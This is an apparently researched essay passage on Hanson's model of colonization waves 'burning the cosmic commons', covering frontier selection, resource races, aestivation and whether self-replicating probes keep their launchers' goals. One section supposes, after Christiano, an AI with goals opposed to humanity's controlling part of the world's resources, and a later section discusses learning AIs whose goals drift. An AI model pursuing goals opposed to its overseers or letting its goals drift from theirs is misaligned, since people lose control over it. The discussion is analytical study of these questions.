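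Hanson finds that followers stay longer at each system and try to settle a wider range of systems. If hardness is fixed, they also send more seeds at lower speeds. They are extremely patient about any investment that keeps pace with the wave. In the example, a seed that lands 100 light-years farther out and 383 years later is worth as much as one that lands today, because it is equally close to the front.

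Followers also put more resources into finding out which systems are free. If colonists already hold 90 per cent of the systems ahead, a seed that picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding it free. Suppose telescopes recognize every free system and mistake only a tenth of the occupied ones for free. By Hanson's formula, the chance then rises to 53 per cent, which makes each seed worth about five times as much.

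Almost all seeds leave a system at the same time. If this exodus slows the growth of what remains, the colonists left behind want to launch again as soon as possible instead of rebuilding. Followers are also unwilling to settle for slow growth. If m is the lowest death rate per light-year, v the highest cruising speed and w the speed of the wave, with speeds in light-years per year, colonists won't stay anywhere with a growth rate below

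m·vw/(v − w)

With the example's figures, the minimum growth rate is 3.7 per cent a year, so no one trying to keep up with the front would use a resource on which industry took more than 19 years to double.

A few systems stay empty too. Suppose a system can produce at most a million seeds, of which one in a thousand survives the flight. Followers can then replace themselves only if at least one in a thousand of the surviving seeds finds an empty system. If they choose targets at random, settlement stops when one system in a thousand is still empty.

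Hanson points out, however, that with the example's constant death rate, seeds behind the front would always do better to fly on past the crowded systems, so none would ever land. The model can explain why followers settle anywhere only if a seed's death rate rises with the distance it has flown.

### What the wildfire burns

Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning tree trunks. The kindling is whatever lets a newly landed seed grow quickly into a colony that can launch more seeds. The trunks are resources that take too long to exploit.

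A correspondent asked what settlers could use up, since they would have no reason to destroy something like phosphorus atoms. Hanson replied in the mailing-list post *Burning Cosmic Commons* (1999) that they would use up the resources that support fast growth. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for example, the colonization wave might leave systems with many asteroids but few comets. Stars and large planets could survive because they were of little use for growing fast.

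In the model, the energy used to launch seeds is lost, as are most of the seeds. The share of the cosmic commons lost this way depends on resource requirements that the model doesn't specify, so it doesn't predict that the wave destroys all the matter and energy it passes.

Other colonists could come later for the resources that take longer to exploit. Hanson notes that a second wave from the same origin, moving at much less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have reached much less than half as much space, because volume grows with the cube of speed and 0.79³ is about 0.49. At half the speed, it would have reached an eighth as much. Predictions that ignore later waves might therefore be roughly right for most of the colonized region, as long as the first wave hasn't run into waves from elsewhere.

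That doesn't keep any particular system empty for long. In the example, the first wave reaches a star 10,000 light-years away in about 38,000 years, and a second wave at 79 per cent of its speed arrives only 10,000 years later. Even a wave moving at about 30 kilometres per second, less than twice the speed of Voyager 1, would cross the Milky Way's 100,000 light-years in a billion years. Hanson accepted in 1999 that third and fourth waves might follow, and that lasting life would eventually fill everything, though this might happen more slowly than a simple analysis suggests.

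*Against the Empire* (2008) treats the burning of the cosmic commons as almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism. It argues that humanity, knowing about the danger so early, has to avoid it. That is a good reason not to start such a colonization wave, but it doesn't refute the model, because selection will still act on even a few colonists who ignore the warning if nobody can stop them.

### Life at the frontier

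The 2008 essay describes the lives of frontier colonists a million years from now. Hanson sees at least a 5 per cent chance that its assumptions apply well to at least 5 per cent of humanity's descendants.

Frontier life in the essay is hard, like that of most wild animals and of people who have lived at subsistence level. Colonies grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to the system after their seeds leave. They spend almost nothing on luxuries, because a colony that spent more would grow more slowly and fall behind. Hanson thinks colonists could still find happiness and nobility in such a life. Those at the very front would behave in nearly the same way, and might base their group identities on tiny differences in strategy.

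Colonists at the front readily accept the loss of individual seeds, because such losses average out over many launches, but they are more careful about dangers that could affect a whole region at once. Those who have fallen behind would gamble a moderate speed on a chance of going much faster, even though they might end up going much slower.

In the most intense races, groups of related colonists might cooperate within a long thread of territory that ends at the front. They could keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same star. At the edge of a galaxy, where useful systems become scarce, colonists would save resources before going on, and dwarf galaxies would be valuable places to restock.

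Fast growth and the lack of luxuries follow directly from the model's selection for speed, but the group identities are guesswork. Hanson leaves others to work out a possible ecology of parasites and predators behind the front.

Rapacious colonists also do well in a simulation in *Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013), which compares strategies ranging from mutualism to parasitism. When the maximum colonization speed is a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, parasitism becomes the most common strategy in the galaxy. This gives Hanson limited support, because the simulation assumes that more parasitic civilizations colonize faster.

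### Those who stay behind

If every colonist kept chasing the front, a region that the wave had passed would contain little except wrecked seeds, abandoned colonies and a few untouched systems. In an early objection on the mailing list, David Blenkinsop argued that there could still be "stay at home" settlers even if some people ran for the frontier. Another member suggested in 1998 that mutations would turn some of the pioneers' descendants into squatters. Hanson found the idea plausible but had not modelled it.

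In the "Staying Behind" passage of the 2008 essay, Hanson largely accepts the objection. Colonies near the front can sometimes leave a tiny part of their resources behind and remain competitive for a long time. The colonists who stay with those resources can develop the system instead of competing at the front. If a few people stay at every system, the whole region soon becomes well developed. This takes a little longer if they stay at only a few systems, because they first have to resettle the empty ones nearby.

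In the worked example, selection acts only weakly against leaving resources behind. If every colony left 1 per cent of its resources, the wave would slow by less than a tenth of a per cent. After 10,000 light-years and some 38,000 years, it would be about 27 years behind a wave that left nothing. It would have to travel about 140,000 light-years, farther than the Milky Way is wide, to fall behind by one generation.

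Who stays behind could therefore determine who holds most of the settled universe. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first people to stay in a region can keep it. The region's later character then depends on which colonists at the front left people behind, and how many. Selection for speed barely affects that choice, so Hanson expects it to be somewhat arbitrary.

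This is a major change from the 1998 conclusion. The argument that frontier colonists will be fast and frugal still holds, but it no longer follows that the regions behind them will be empty. A civilization that cared about those regions could leave settlers in each of them and lose very little speed. If defence is weak, though, a later fleet might take what the settlers had built.

### What astronomers might see

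If a wave has already passed the Solar System and left it alone, Hanson expects several traces to remain:

- a wall of new colonies at some distance, possibly very far away
- a shortage of nearby resources that could have supported fast growth
- abandoned mines, launchers and other waste where those resources used to be
- the remains and exhaust of seeds

In the draft abstract of March 1998, Hanson expected large numbers of used-up systems and crashed seeds. The colonists would have had no particular reason to hide any of this.

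The model explains less well why nearby stars look natural. Hanson cites a survey of 230 of them, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1 per cent of each star's light. This fits the model only if projects as large as a Dyson swarm take too long to be worthwhile. In another post, Hanson suggests that colonists might not stay long enough to build anything visible.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that machines could take Mercury apart in 31 years, which is a problem for that explanation. A colony that stayed for 272 years, as in the example, would have plenty of time to build a swarm and use it to launch its seeds. Abandoned swarms should therefore be common, unless the colonists recycled the collectors when they left.

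An empty neighbourhood has other possible explanations. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes models in which stars drift and settlements eventually die out, leaving clusters of inhabited worlds with unvisited gaps between them. Earth could be in one of those gaps. Hanson (1998) took the lifelessness of nearby space as evidence that expanding life is extremely rare in *The Great Filter*, written a few months after the paper on the cosmic commons. That explanation requires no earlier wave.

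### How much depends on short hops

Hanson's paper remains unpublished, although by 1999 the astronomy journal *Icarus* had asked for a revised version. The paper ends with a list of omissions. Hanson considers the most serious to be that the model does not properly treat slower waves whose colonists want different things. The model also does not cover in detail attitudes to risk, cooperation between colonies or gradual changes in what colonists value. It assumes that dust and gas are evenly distributed, and it leaves out possible collisions between waves.

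The model also leaves out the start of colonization, a gap that matters more for a race that starts in the Solar System. It describes a wave far from its origin, after technology has stopped improving. Hanson says that the start needs more attention, including when to leave, how to treat risks that affect everyone and what to do about new technology. The earlier models of overtaking and preemption deal with parts of this, but they don't show how the first launches would turn into a steady wave.

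Armstrong and Sandberg object that the model relies on short hops. Their own plan takes only two or three generations of probes, so selection has very little opportunity to change the colonists' behaviour. They conclude that a civilization spreading this way would have no tendency to waste resources. That goes slightly too far, because rivals might still spend heavily on a single direct race, even without many generations of selection.

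The disagreement is largely about how far a seed can fly before something destroys it. In the worked example, the best hop is ten times the average distance a seed survives. If that average is 10 light-years, the best hop is 100 light-years, and a wave needs about 500 generations to cover 50,000 light-years. If the average were 10,000 light-years, the best hop would be 100,000, and one generation could reach across the galaxy. In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, 40 probes fly to each galaxy at 0.99c. If one in 40 survived the flight to the most distant galaxies, the average survival distance would be billions of light-years. That figure is for the thin space between galaxies, and seeds would be destroyed sooner in the dustier space between stars.

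The high value of hardness makes the problem worse for Hanson, because selection favours tougher seeds, which make longer hops worthwhile, and longer hops leave fewer generations for selection to work on. The process stops only if the resources needed for extra toughness eventually grow faster than its value, or if physics sets a limit. In the 2008 essay, Hanson assumes that no seed can travel a million light-years both quickly and reliably in a single voyage. Such a limit would ensure many generations on a journey across the reachable universe, but a seed could still cross the whole Milky Way in one voyage, well within the limit.

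## How much would be burned

"Burning the cosmic commons" sounds like a great loss, but the phrase doesn't say how great. The quantity to ask for is a share:

share burned = (resources spent on getting ahead of rivals) / (all usable resources in reach)

Anything that a sole owner would also have spent on settling the same region doesn't count.

Hanson never estimates what share would be burned, but he expects less destruction than the physicists Barrow and Tipler did, who predicted that a colonization wave would exhaust the material resources behind it.

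The share burned also depends on which resources count as usable. Over its life of about ten billion years, the Sun radiates 0.07 per cent of its mass-energy. If our descendants can use only starlight, a given amount of burning therefore uses up a share of the available energy about 1,500 times as large as it would if they could turn all matter into energy. Some rare material might be more important than either. In a mailing-list reply to Hanson, Blenkinsop (1999) complained that nobody had identified the resource frontier colonists would run short of, and suggested natural antimatter, magnetic monopoles or miniature black holes. A wave of colonists could use up such a resource everywhere while consuming very little of the galaxy's mass.

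Rivals can burn resources by flying faster or by sending more probes, and the two give very different totals.

### Flying faster

At high speeds, a probe's lag behind light over L light-years is about L/(2γ²) years. Ten times the energy therefore cuts the lag to about a hundredth, but each further tenfold increase saves fewer years. The table gives the figures for a flight of a million light-years. The last column shows how much mass a perfect engine would have to turn into energy, per kilogram of probe, for each year saved compared with the row above.

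| Lorentz factor | Lag behind light | Time gained on the row above | Mass converted per year gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 years | – | – |
| 100 | 50 years | about 5,000 years | 18 grams |
| 1,000 | 6 months | 49.5 years | 18 kilograms |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 months | 18 tonnes |

In each row, arriving a year sooner burns a thousand times as many resources as in the row before. If the first to arrive keeps everything, rivals may not stop around the second or third row, because a lead of a few hours would be worth a whole star. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays and only the highest bidder wins. On average, two equally matched bidders together spend as much as the prize is worth. In theory, a race for speed with no upper limit could burn the full value of every star.

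A side would have to launch a single one-tonne probe at a Lorentz factor of about 2 × 10²⁵ to burn 1 per cent of the Sun's mass-energy on it, which is far beyond the limit in practice. Sandberg considers an extreme case of 10⁸, where light left over from the Big Bang would start to produce pairs of particles as it struck the probe. Launching a one-tonne probe at that speed would take as much energy as the Sun emits in 23 seconds.

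A side that runs on starlight is also limited by the time it takes to collect energy. Suppose it uses all of the Sun's output, with perfect efficiency, to send a one-tonne probe to each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, and launches only after collecting all the energy. A probe bound for a star 50,000 light-years away would arrive soonest if launched at a Lorentz factor of about 300. Collecting the energy would take about 200 days, and the probe would arrive about 100 days after light sent at launch. At a Lorentz factor of 1,000, collecting the energy would take nearly two years and save about 90 days of flight. The best plan uses 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of the Sun's mass-energy. The heating limits described earlier would probably keep the probes to lower speeds.

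Much of this energy wouldn't be wasted, because a sole owner would also want the faster probe. Arriving 5,000 years earlier would let the owner collect 5,000 more years of the target star's light. Raising a one-tonne probe from a Lorentz factor of 10 to 100 takes only as much extra energy as the Sun gives off in about 20 millionths of a second.

Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion for the whole reachable universe. The energy for a launch grows in proportion to γ, so the radius of the region a group must harvest to supply it grows only as the cube root. Going from a Lorentz factor of 2 to 10⁸ multiplies that radius by 464. Even if the slower launch used up an entire solar system, the faster one would use up a hundred million of them, or one in 10¹⁴ of the stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe. At a more modest Lorentz factor of 3.7, the mass-energy of one solar system could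 send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to every one of those stars. (Sandberg's paper gives a tenth of that, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

These figures cover one launch from one origin. If every newly settled region spends a fixed share of its resources on the next launch, the total burned grows with the territory. That could happen when rivals compete on speed alone, but it is a much more serious possibility when they compete by numbers.

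### Sending more probes

Once both sides fly at top speed, either can still improve its odds by sending more probes, with no obvious point at which to stop. The computer scientist Wei Dai has proposed a toy contest that shows how much two rivals might burn this way.

Two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If side A burns an amount *a* and side B burns *b*, measured in galaxies, each gets a share of the second galaxy in proportion to what it burned. A ends up with

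0.5 − a + a/(a + b)

Each side keeps burning until burning a little more would win only as much as it burns. When both sides burn the same amount, *a*, a little extra burning wins 1/(4*a*) times as much new territory, so they stop at *a* = 0.25. Each has then burned half of what it owned, and they split the second galaxy evenly. Each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if neither had burned anything. Together they have burned a quarter of the total.

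That quarter depends on Dai making the prize as large as the original stake. If the prize is V galaxies, each side wants to burn V/4 galaxies but can't burn more than the half galaxy it owns.

| Prize, in galaxies | Burned by each side | Burned in total | Share of everything burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 9% |
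| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 1% |

The share of the total that is burned peaks at one third, when the prize is twice the stake. With larger prizes, the rivals burn everything they have, but that is a smaller share of the total.

More rivals would increase the loss. If ten equal sides shared the first galaxy and competed for one more, each would burn nine-tenths of its holding, and 45 per cent of the total would be lost instead of 25 per cent.

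The result also depends on how much extra spending improves a side's odds. If the shares depend on *aʳ* and *bʳ* instead of *a* and *b*, two equal sides burn rV/4 each. Together they burn 5 per cent of the prize when r is 0.1, and as much as the whole prize is worth when r is 2. Dai sets r at 1, but there is little evidence for any particular value.

To burn half a galaxy on winning another, the two sides have to burn an average of half a star for every star they want. At a Lorentz factor of 12, half the Sun's mass-energy would be enough for nearly 10²⁶ one-tonne probes, which together would weigh as much as 44 Jupiters. If the probes are like lottery tickets, as in Sandberg's comparison, it is hard to believe that a second batch of 10²⁶ would much improve a side's chances of landing first. If the fleets fight on arrival, though, total mass might matter a great deal, and r could be 1 or higher.

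### When each prize pays for the next

The low figures at the bottom of the table are based on the assumption that there is only one contest. But the winners might burn the territory they gain to win the next contest farther out, and keep doing this as they expand.

If, with Dai's original numbers, the sides compete for another galaxy of the same size after each contest, using only what they hold in the newest one because everything else is too far behind, each contest burns half a galaxy. After ten contests they have burned 5 galaxies out of 11, or 45 per cent, and the share approaches one half as the race continues.

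Repeated contests don't necessarily waste much. If rivals start with one galaxy between them and compete first for 100 galaxies and then for 10,000, they could burn everything they held before the last contest and still lose only 101 galaxies out of 10,101, again 1 per cent. A long race is very wasteful only when each new prize is about as large as the holdings that rivals burn to win it.

The distance a probe can fly is therefore crucial to how much is wasted, as well as to Hanson's selection effect. If probes launch directly from the Solar System to 250 billion stars, the prize is 250 billion times the stake, so the rivals could burn the entire Sun and lose about 4 parts in 10¹² of the total. If the wave instead advances by hops of 100 light-years, then at 10,000 light-years out each shell of stars is only 2 per cent larger than the one before, so the repeated contest with equal prizes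 describes this case much better.

Dai thinks something similar could happen between galaxies. If probes can't usefully fly more than about ten times the typical distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies along the way will keep finding new targets just within range. With Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies, that range would be roughly 100 million light-years, and a wave would need about 170 stages to reach the edge. By then each shell would be hardly bigger than the last. Rivals who burned half of every shell would lose nearly half of the reachable universe. If they burned every shell completely to win the next one, less than 2 per cent would survive, all of it in the outermost shell.

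Those figures are based on the assumption that each region spends its own resources on the contest. In March 1998, Dai asked Hanson on a mailing list whether competing regions would concentrate their resources on their borders and leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted they would stay untouched for very long, but said it would take a model to find out.

A fast frontier would protect the interior behind it to some extent. If the frontier moves at 0.99c, supplies that leave at 0.9999c from a colony 1,000 light-years behind need about 100,000 years to catch up, and by then the frontier has moved about 100,000 light-years further. A side therefore gains little by stripping its interior to supply the frontier. But this protects a region only after the frontier has passed, and its owners could have burned it while it was still at the frontier.

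### Greenblatt, Dai and Ord

The size of the loss matters to an argument about dividing the universe between humans and machines. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that an AI with goals opposed to ours controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. One might hope that humans would then get 99 per cent of the universe, based on an argument Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor. If the humans form 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans can copy any strategy the AI might use.

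Taylor's argument is about unit-sum games, in which the players divide a fixed total. Dai objects that a space race isn't such a game, because the players can burn part of the total to get a larger share of what remains.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that the total burned is close to fixed. Greenblatt expects that a small fraction of a side's resources would be enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the maximum speed, so burning more would hardly help. Greenblatt acknowledged not having studied the question closely. The arithmetic above supports this view on speed. Whether it also holds for the number of probes depends on whether extra probes stop helping, and Dai set up the contest on the assumption that they don't.

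Ord, who then joined the discussion, had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlement would waste most of the galaxy's resources, but had lowered that credence to about 30 per cent after looking into it. Ord pointed out that Hanson's papers contain no estimate of the fraction lost and are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. Ord's other reasons were the diminishing returns to speed, the shielding that faster probes need, and the possibility of reaching every star in the galaxy in one or two hops. Ord acknowledged that short hops are more of a problem between galaxies and that a race in numbers might bring back the waste. On balance, Ord thought we are quite ignorant and don't yet have strong arguments on either side.

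### Can anyone burn a star quickly?

Ord argues that rivals who depend on starlight can't burn much of a galaxy before the race for it ends. Even if they used all the light that its stars gave off during the race, they would use only a tiny part of the energy the stars contain. The Sun radiates about 7 parts in 10¹¹ of its mass-energy in 1,000 years, and about 7 parts in a billion in the 100,000 years that light needs to cross the Milky Way.

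Dai answers that they may not have to depend on starlight. A black hole slowly loses mass by giving off a faint glow called Hawking radiation. Small black holes glow much more brightly than large ones, so an advanced industry could in principle make small ones out of ordinary matter and use them to turn that matter into energy.

Physics doesn't rule this out, but the engineering would be very demanding. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would emit less than 10⁻²⁸ watts, too little to be useful. To convert the Sun's mass within 1,000 years, engineers would have to divide it into some 3 × 10²¹ black holes of about 700,000 tonnes each. Each would be roughly a thousandth the size of a proton, and nobody knows how to squeeze matter into such a small space. While they lasted, the black holes would together give off about 15 billion times the Sun's present output. If half of that became waste heat,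 the radiators would have to cover a sphere about a light-year in radius to stay below 200 °C.

Burning a star more slowly makes the heat problem easier. If the burn takes a million years, the power is 1,000 times lower and the sphere can shrink to about a thirtieth of a light-year. A race within one galaxy would end long before the burn did. Between galaxies, a pause of a million years adds only 1 per cent to the time needed to travel 100 million light-years, so colonies would have time to burn whole stars if they could make the black holes at all. Ord's point about time is therefore strong for the race across the Milky Way but much weaker for the race beyond it, where most of the resources are.

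Comparing the light that racers burn with the full mass-energy of the stars is fair only if someone can eventually use that mass-energy. If nobody ever can, starlight is the only usable energy from the stars, and a race lasting billions of years could waste a large part of it. If somebody can, the racers may also learn to use the mass-energy. The low estimate for a long race is therefore most reliable if converting mass to energy is possible but slow.

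### What early use would cost

Sandberg finds no support for the view that large-scale settlement wastes significant resources, but warns that conflicts or bad incentives in the early universe might still be disastrous, because using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰.

The number comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). The paper starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At temperature T, this is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running its operations reversibly, but it must still erase bits to correct errors and reuse memory. At today's background temperature of about 3 kelvin, a joule can erase about 3.5 × 10²² bits. The universe cools as it expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years the background will reach a final temperature near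 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A joule could then erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits.

A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible would therefore gather resources, store them and wait. Sandberg and colleagues call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through a hot season, and propose it as a reason we see no aliens. The civilization would have reason to wake once the universe reached its final temperature, since waiting longer would bring no further gain. Sandberg and colleagues also assume that civilizations have solved their internal coordination problems and can defend what they hold. Rivals in a race may have neither advantage. A side that expects to lose its territory has good reason to use it now, even if it would be worth much more later.

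Even on this argument, multiplying the energy burned in a race by 10³⁰ overstates the loss. If a side uses up a fraction u of its resources early and saves the rest, it loses about a fraction u of the computation it could have had. A side that uses a billionth of its resources to launch probes therefore loses about a billionth of that computation. It loses the full factor of 10³⁰ only if it uses practically everything early, so the warning is about rivals who feel forced to use up all their resources, and hardly applies to the launches themselves.

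The factor is in serious doubt. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the resource a computer uses up is negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of its maximum disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that a computer must dump its disorder into the cosmic background, but today's universe contains many other things that could take it. For example, an engine running between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and push the disorder into the cold one until the two reach the same temperature. This process doesn't use the background, so the background's temperature doesn't matter and waiting brings no benefit.

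Bennett and colleagues find that a reason to wait appears only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has let that matter come to a single temperature. Their formula makes the number of bits it can then erase proportional to

T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)

where T_R is the temperature of the stored matter and T that of the background. With stored matter at 300 kelvin, the expression equals 94 against today's background and 992 against one ten times colder. A civilization that drained its store at once would get the 94 and almost nothing more, because as the background cooled it would keep using up each small temperature difference before it could grow. Waiting would be worth a factor of about ten here. But Bennett and colleagues add that even then a civilization could seal off some of the background radiation in a container and use it as a fresh reservoir, as long as it could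 still find matter to build the container.

This objection seems right about today's universe, where stars are far hotter than the space around them. Bennett and colleagues are more cautious about the distant future, because their model treats the background as infinitely large. They warn that the real background's limited supply of photons could undermine both the original argument and their own reply.

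A race can still do harm even if the objection is right, because energy that escapes into the background is lost for good on either account, whether it leaves as exhaust or as unused starlight. Rivals would also have more to compete for, since even cold, inert matter has some value if it can hold trapped radiation. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is a further incentive to control as much of it as possible.

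Dai raises another kind of loss, which could occur even if nobody burned anything. The amount of disorder a black hole can absorb grows with the square of its mass. If that capacity turned out to limit computation, two rivals who each built a black hole from half of a galaxy's matter would together have only half the capacity of a single owner who put all of it into one. Ten equal owners would together have a tenth. They could avoid the loss by pooling their matter, but each would then have to trust the others with access to the combined black hole.

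## Copying errors, haste and whether the launchers' goals survive

Settling a galaxy does the launchers little good if their probes no longer pursue the launchers' goals. Copying errors might change those goals over many generations, or groups that want only to spread might expand faster than everyone else. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman proposed a thought experiment about how large an advantage such groups would have.

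### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In one thought experiment, two neighbouring civilizations begin to expand into an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, even though Hanson's model of the frontier seems to favour a civilization that devotes all its resources to speed. He reasoned that the Eudaimonians could race just as hard until they reached the farthest galaxies, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

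Instructions for what to do after the race would add very little to the data a probe carries. Its AI, star maps and technical designs might fill many exabytes, and Shulman supposed that the instructions would add about a billionth to that, or one gigabyte per exabyte. They could state the goal in full or just tell the probe to obey orders that arrive later from behind the frontier.

Engines, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data storage, so Shulman put the loss of speed at perhaps a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, about 600 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Chance differences in the spacing of stars or the number of collisions would matter far more.

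In an endless universe, even a speed advantage of a trillionth would be decisive, because after a trillion trillion light-years the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and could have surrounded the Eudaimonians. But the reachable universe is finite. In the earlier example, where the wave advances 100 light-years per generation, the Locusts would need a trillion generations to get one generation ahead, and the edge of the reachable universe is only about 165 million generations away.

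Shulman also expected the Eudaimonians to burn fewer resources. At first, both sides would strip the systems behind the frontier whenever this made the frontier noticeably faster, since early speed would win them more territory later. As unclaimed galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain them less, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

Hanson accepted much of this in a reply. A group that controls a large part of the early frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources. To do so, it has to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and wait to use each system for its own purposes until that system is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much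 patience.

Shulman's answer depends on accurate copying, because selection does nothing to preserve a goal that has no effect until the race is over. An error in a probe's navigation data would probably destroy the probe before it could copy the error, but a probe whose final instructions had turned into nonsense would fly as well as before. Assadi warns that competition in space might gradually eliminate such "vestigial" goals, much as whales lost their feet.

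One critic also argued that mutants without the goal of creating happiness might do better at the frontier, and that if defence is weak, everyone might have to put all their resources into attack and defence to survive. The critic doubted that anyone would give probes that goal without gaining from it personally. Shulman replied that Locust probes would attract little support, whereas probes that carry out their launchers' wishes could also provide defence and send back information.

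The objection about mutants is weak as long as the race lasts, because on Shulman's figures a mutant that lost the goal would be only a trillionth faster. The objection about defence is stronger. With the fivefold defensive advantage that Stone guessed, the Eudaimonians could hold off an equally rich Locust neighbour and still use four-fifths of their system for good lives. If attack and defence were equally strong, they would need the whole system for defence. Shulman thought they could at least use their resources quickly, before anyone took them.

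### Keeping stored instructions intact

Damage to stored data is the easiest threat to deal with. A computer can keep several copies of each bit, compare them regularly and reset any that disagree with the majority. A reply in the discussion of *AGI and lock in*, an essay on whether advanced AI could preserve a set of values indefinitely, calculates how many copies are needed.

The reply assumes that each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day, a typical rate for ordinary computer memory. At that rate, a single bit has a 0.4 per cent chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. With three copies and a daily reset, an error becomes permanent only if two copies flip on the same day, but a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still collect a million or two errors over the billion years. With five copies, the whole petabyte has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving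 intact. Keeping five copies at each of five sites, in case of accidents, requires 25 times the storage of a single copy.

Another participant asked whether so much redundancy would make a civilization less competitive. The reply was that copying all data this way would, but protecting a few crucial files would take little storage. Twenty-five copies of the Eudaimonians' 10 gigabytes of instructions would take up 250 gigabytes, a tiny part of 10 exabytes. By the same arithmetic, even five copies have about a 4 in 10¹⁶ chance of a permanent error during a 383-year generation. If radiation in deep space made bits flip 1,000 times as often, the chance would rise to about 4 in 10 million, but two more copies would cut it to 2 in 10¹⁴.

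These figures apply only to independent errors, so they don't cover a design flaw or an attack that affects every copy at once. They also depend on someone keeping the power on and replacing worn-out hardware, which is harder on a long flight than in a settled system.

Error-correcting codes protect data more efficiently than repetition. They add check bits calculated from the data, and the pattern of mismatches shows which bit is wrong. A simple Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any single error among the seven. Keeping three copies of the four bits would take 12. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) considers several earlier safeguards and concludes that only such codes would work on an interstellar probe. The others were kill switches that cut off centrally supplied materials.

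Before launch, a colony can also check each new probe's data by computing a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, and comparing it with the launchers' original checksum. If the checksum has 256 bits, a randomly damaged file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching. The colony has to use the original because a comparison with the parent probe would miss any error the parent already had.

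Launchers who want their goals to survive need probes that stop working when anything important changes. Drawing on an argument by the physicist Frank Tipler, *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley 2011) suggests that a simple checksum might be enough to keep any mutated probe from ever working. By contrast, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted a self-replicating machine that could withstand some kinds of mutation, because he was interested in how machines might evolve greater complexity (Freitas and Merkle 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*).

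Wiley also compares probes with cells. Filling the galaxy takes roughly 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, yet many people never get cancer. Wiley concludes that a galaxy-wide fleet should have about a hundred-thousandth of one person's cancer risk, even without better engineering. But this assumes that copying a whole factory goes wrong no more often than copying a cell, which nobody has shown.

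### When the data survive but the goals change

A probe run by an AI that learns may come to act on different goals even if its instructions stay intact. *AGI and lock in* argues that redundancy and error correction would be enough to preserve an AI's goals if they were stored in a file separate from everything it learned. But human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if an AI's values were too, new experiences could occasionally shift them.

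One solution is to prevent learning. In *To evolve or not to evolve*, Ellery and Eiben propose fixing the neural weights of self-replicating machines on the Moon so that they can't learn while they work. This is harder for a probe that has to build industry in a system nobody has visited. A compromise would be to let each colony learn but start every new probe from the original AI, adding only maps and engineering data. Assadi notes that people could also reset an AI to an earlier state if its goals drifted. But each reset would discard some useful experience, so a group that used resets might advance more slowly than one that didn't.

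Resets can't settle what the instructions mean in cases the launchers never considered. Two Eudaimonian colonies with identical files that pass every check might still disagree about whether a simulated mind counts as a person, or whether a life without any hardship is a rich one.

Shulman's other option, sending orders from behind the frontier, would let people at home settle such questions later. Their messages could easily catch a slow frontier. If it moves at 0.26c, an order sent 1,000 years after launch reaches it in about year 1,350, counting from launch, but at 0.99c the order doesn't arrive until year 100,000. Probes would also need a way to confirm who had sent an order, and the senders' own values might have changed by then. One commenter welcomed such change, calling it bizarre to dictate the values of beings billions of years in the future, who would know better than we do what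 they want.

### Errors in the machinery

Faults can also pass from one generation to the next through hardware. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning about "physical mutation", in which a badly built robot arm builds other arms with the same fault, although the blueprint hasn't changed.

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, Kowald (2016) argues that such faults could stop a colonization wave. The idea comes from cell biology. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so inaccurate ribosomes build even less accurate ones. Below a critical accuracy, the errors multiply until the cell can no longer make proteins, a failure biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, the error rate stabilizes, as it normally does in living cells.

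In Kowald's toy model, each generation of probes works only a fraction q as well as the one before. After n generations, a probe's ability to function is S = qⁿ, and the time it needs to copy itself is

T = k/(S − S_d)

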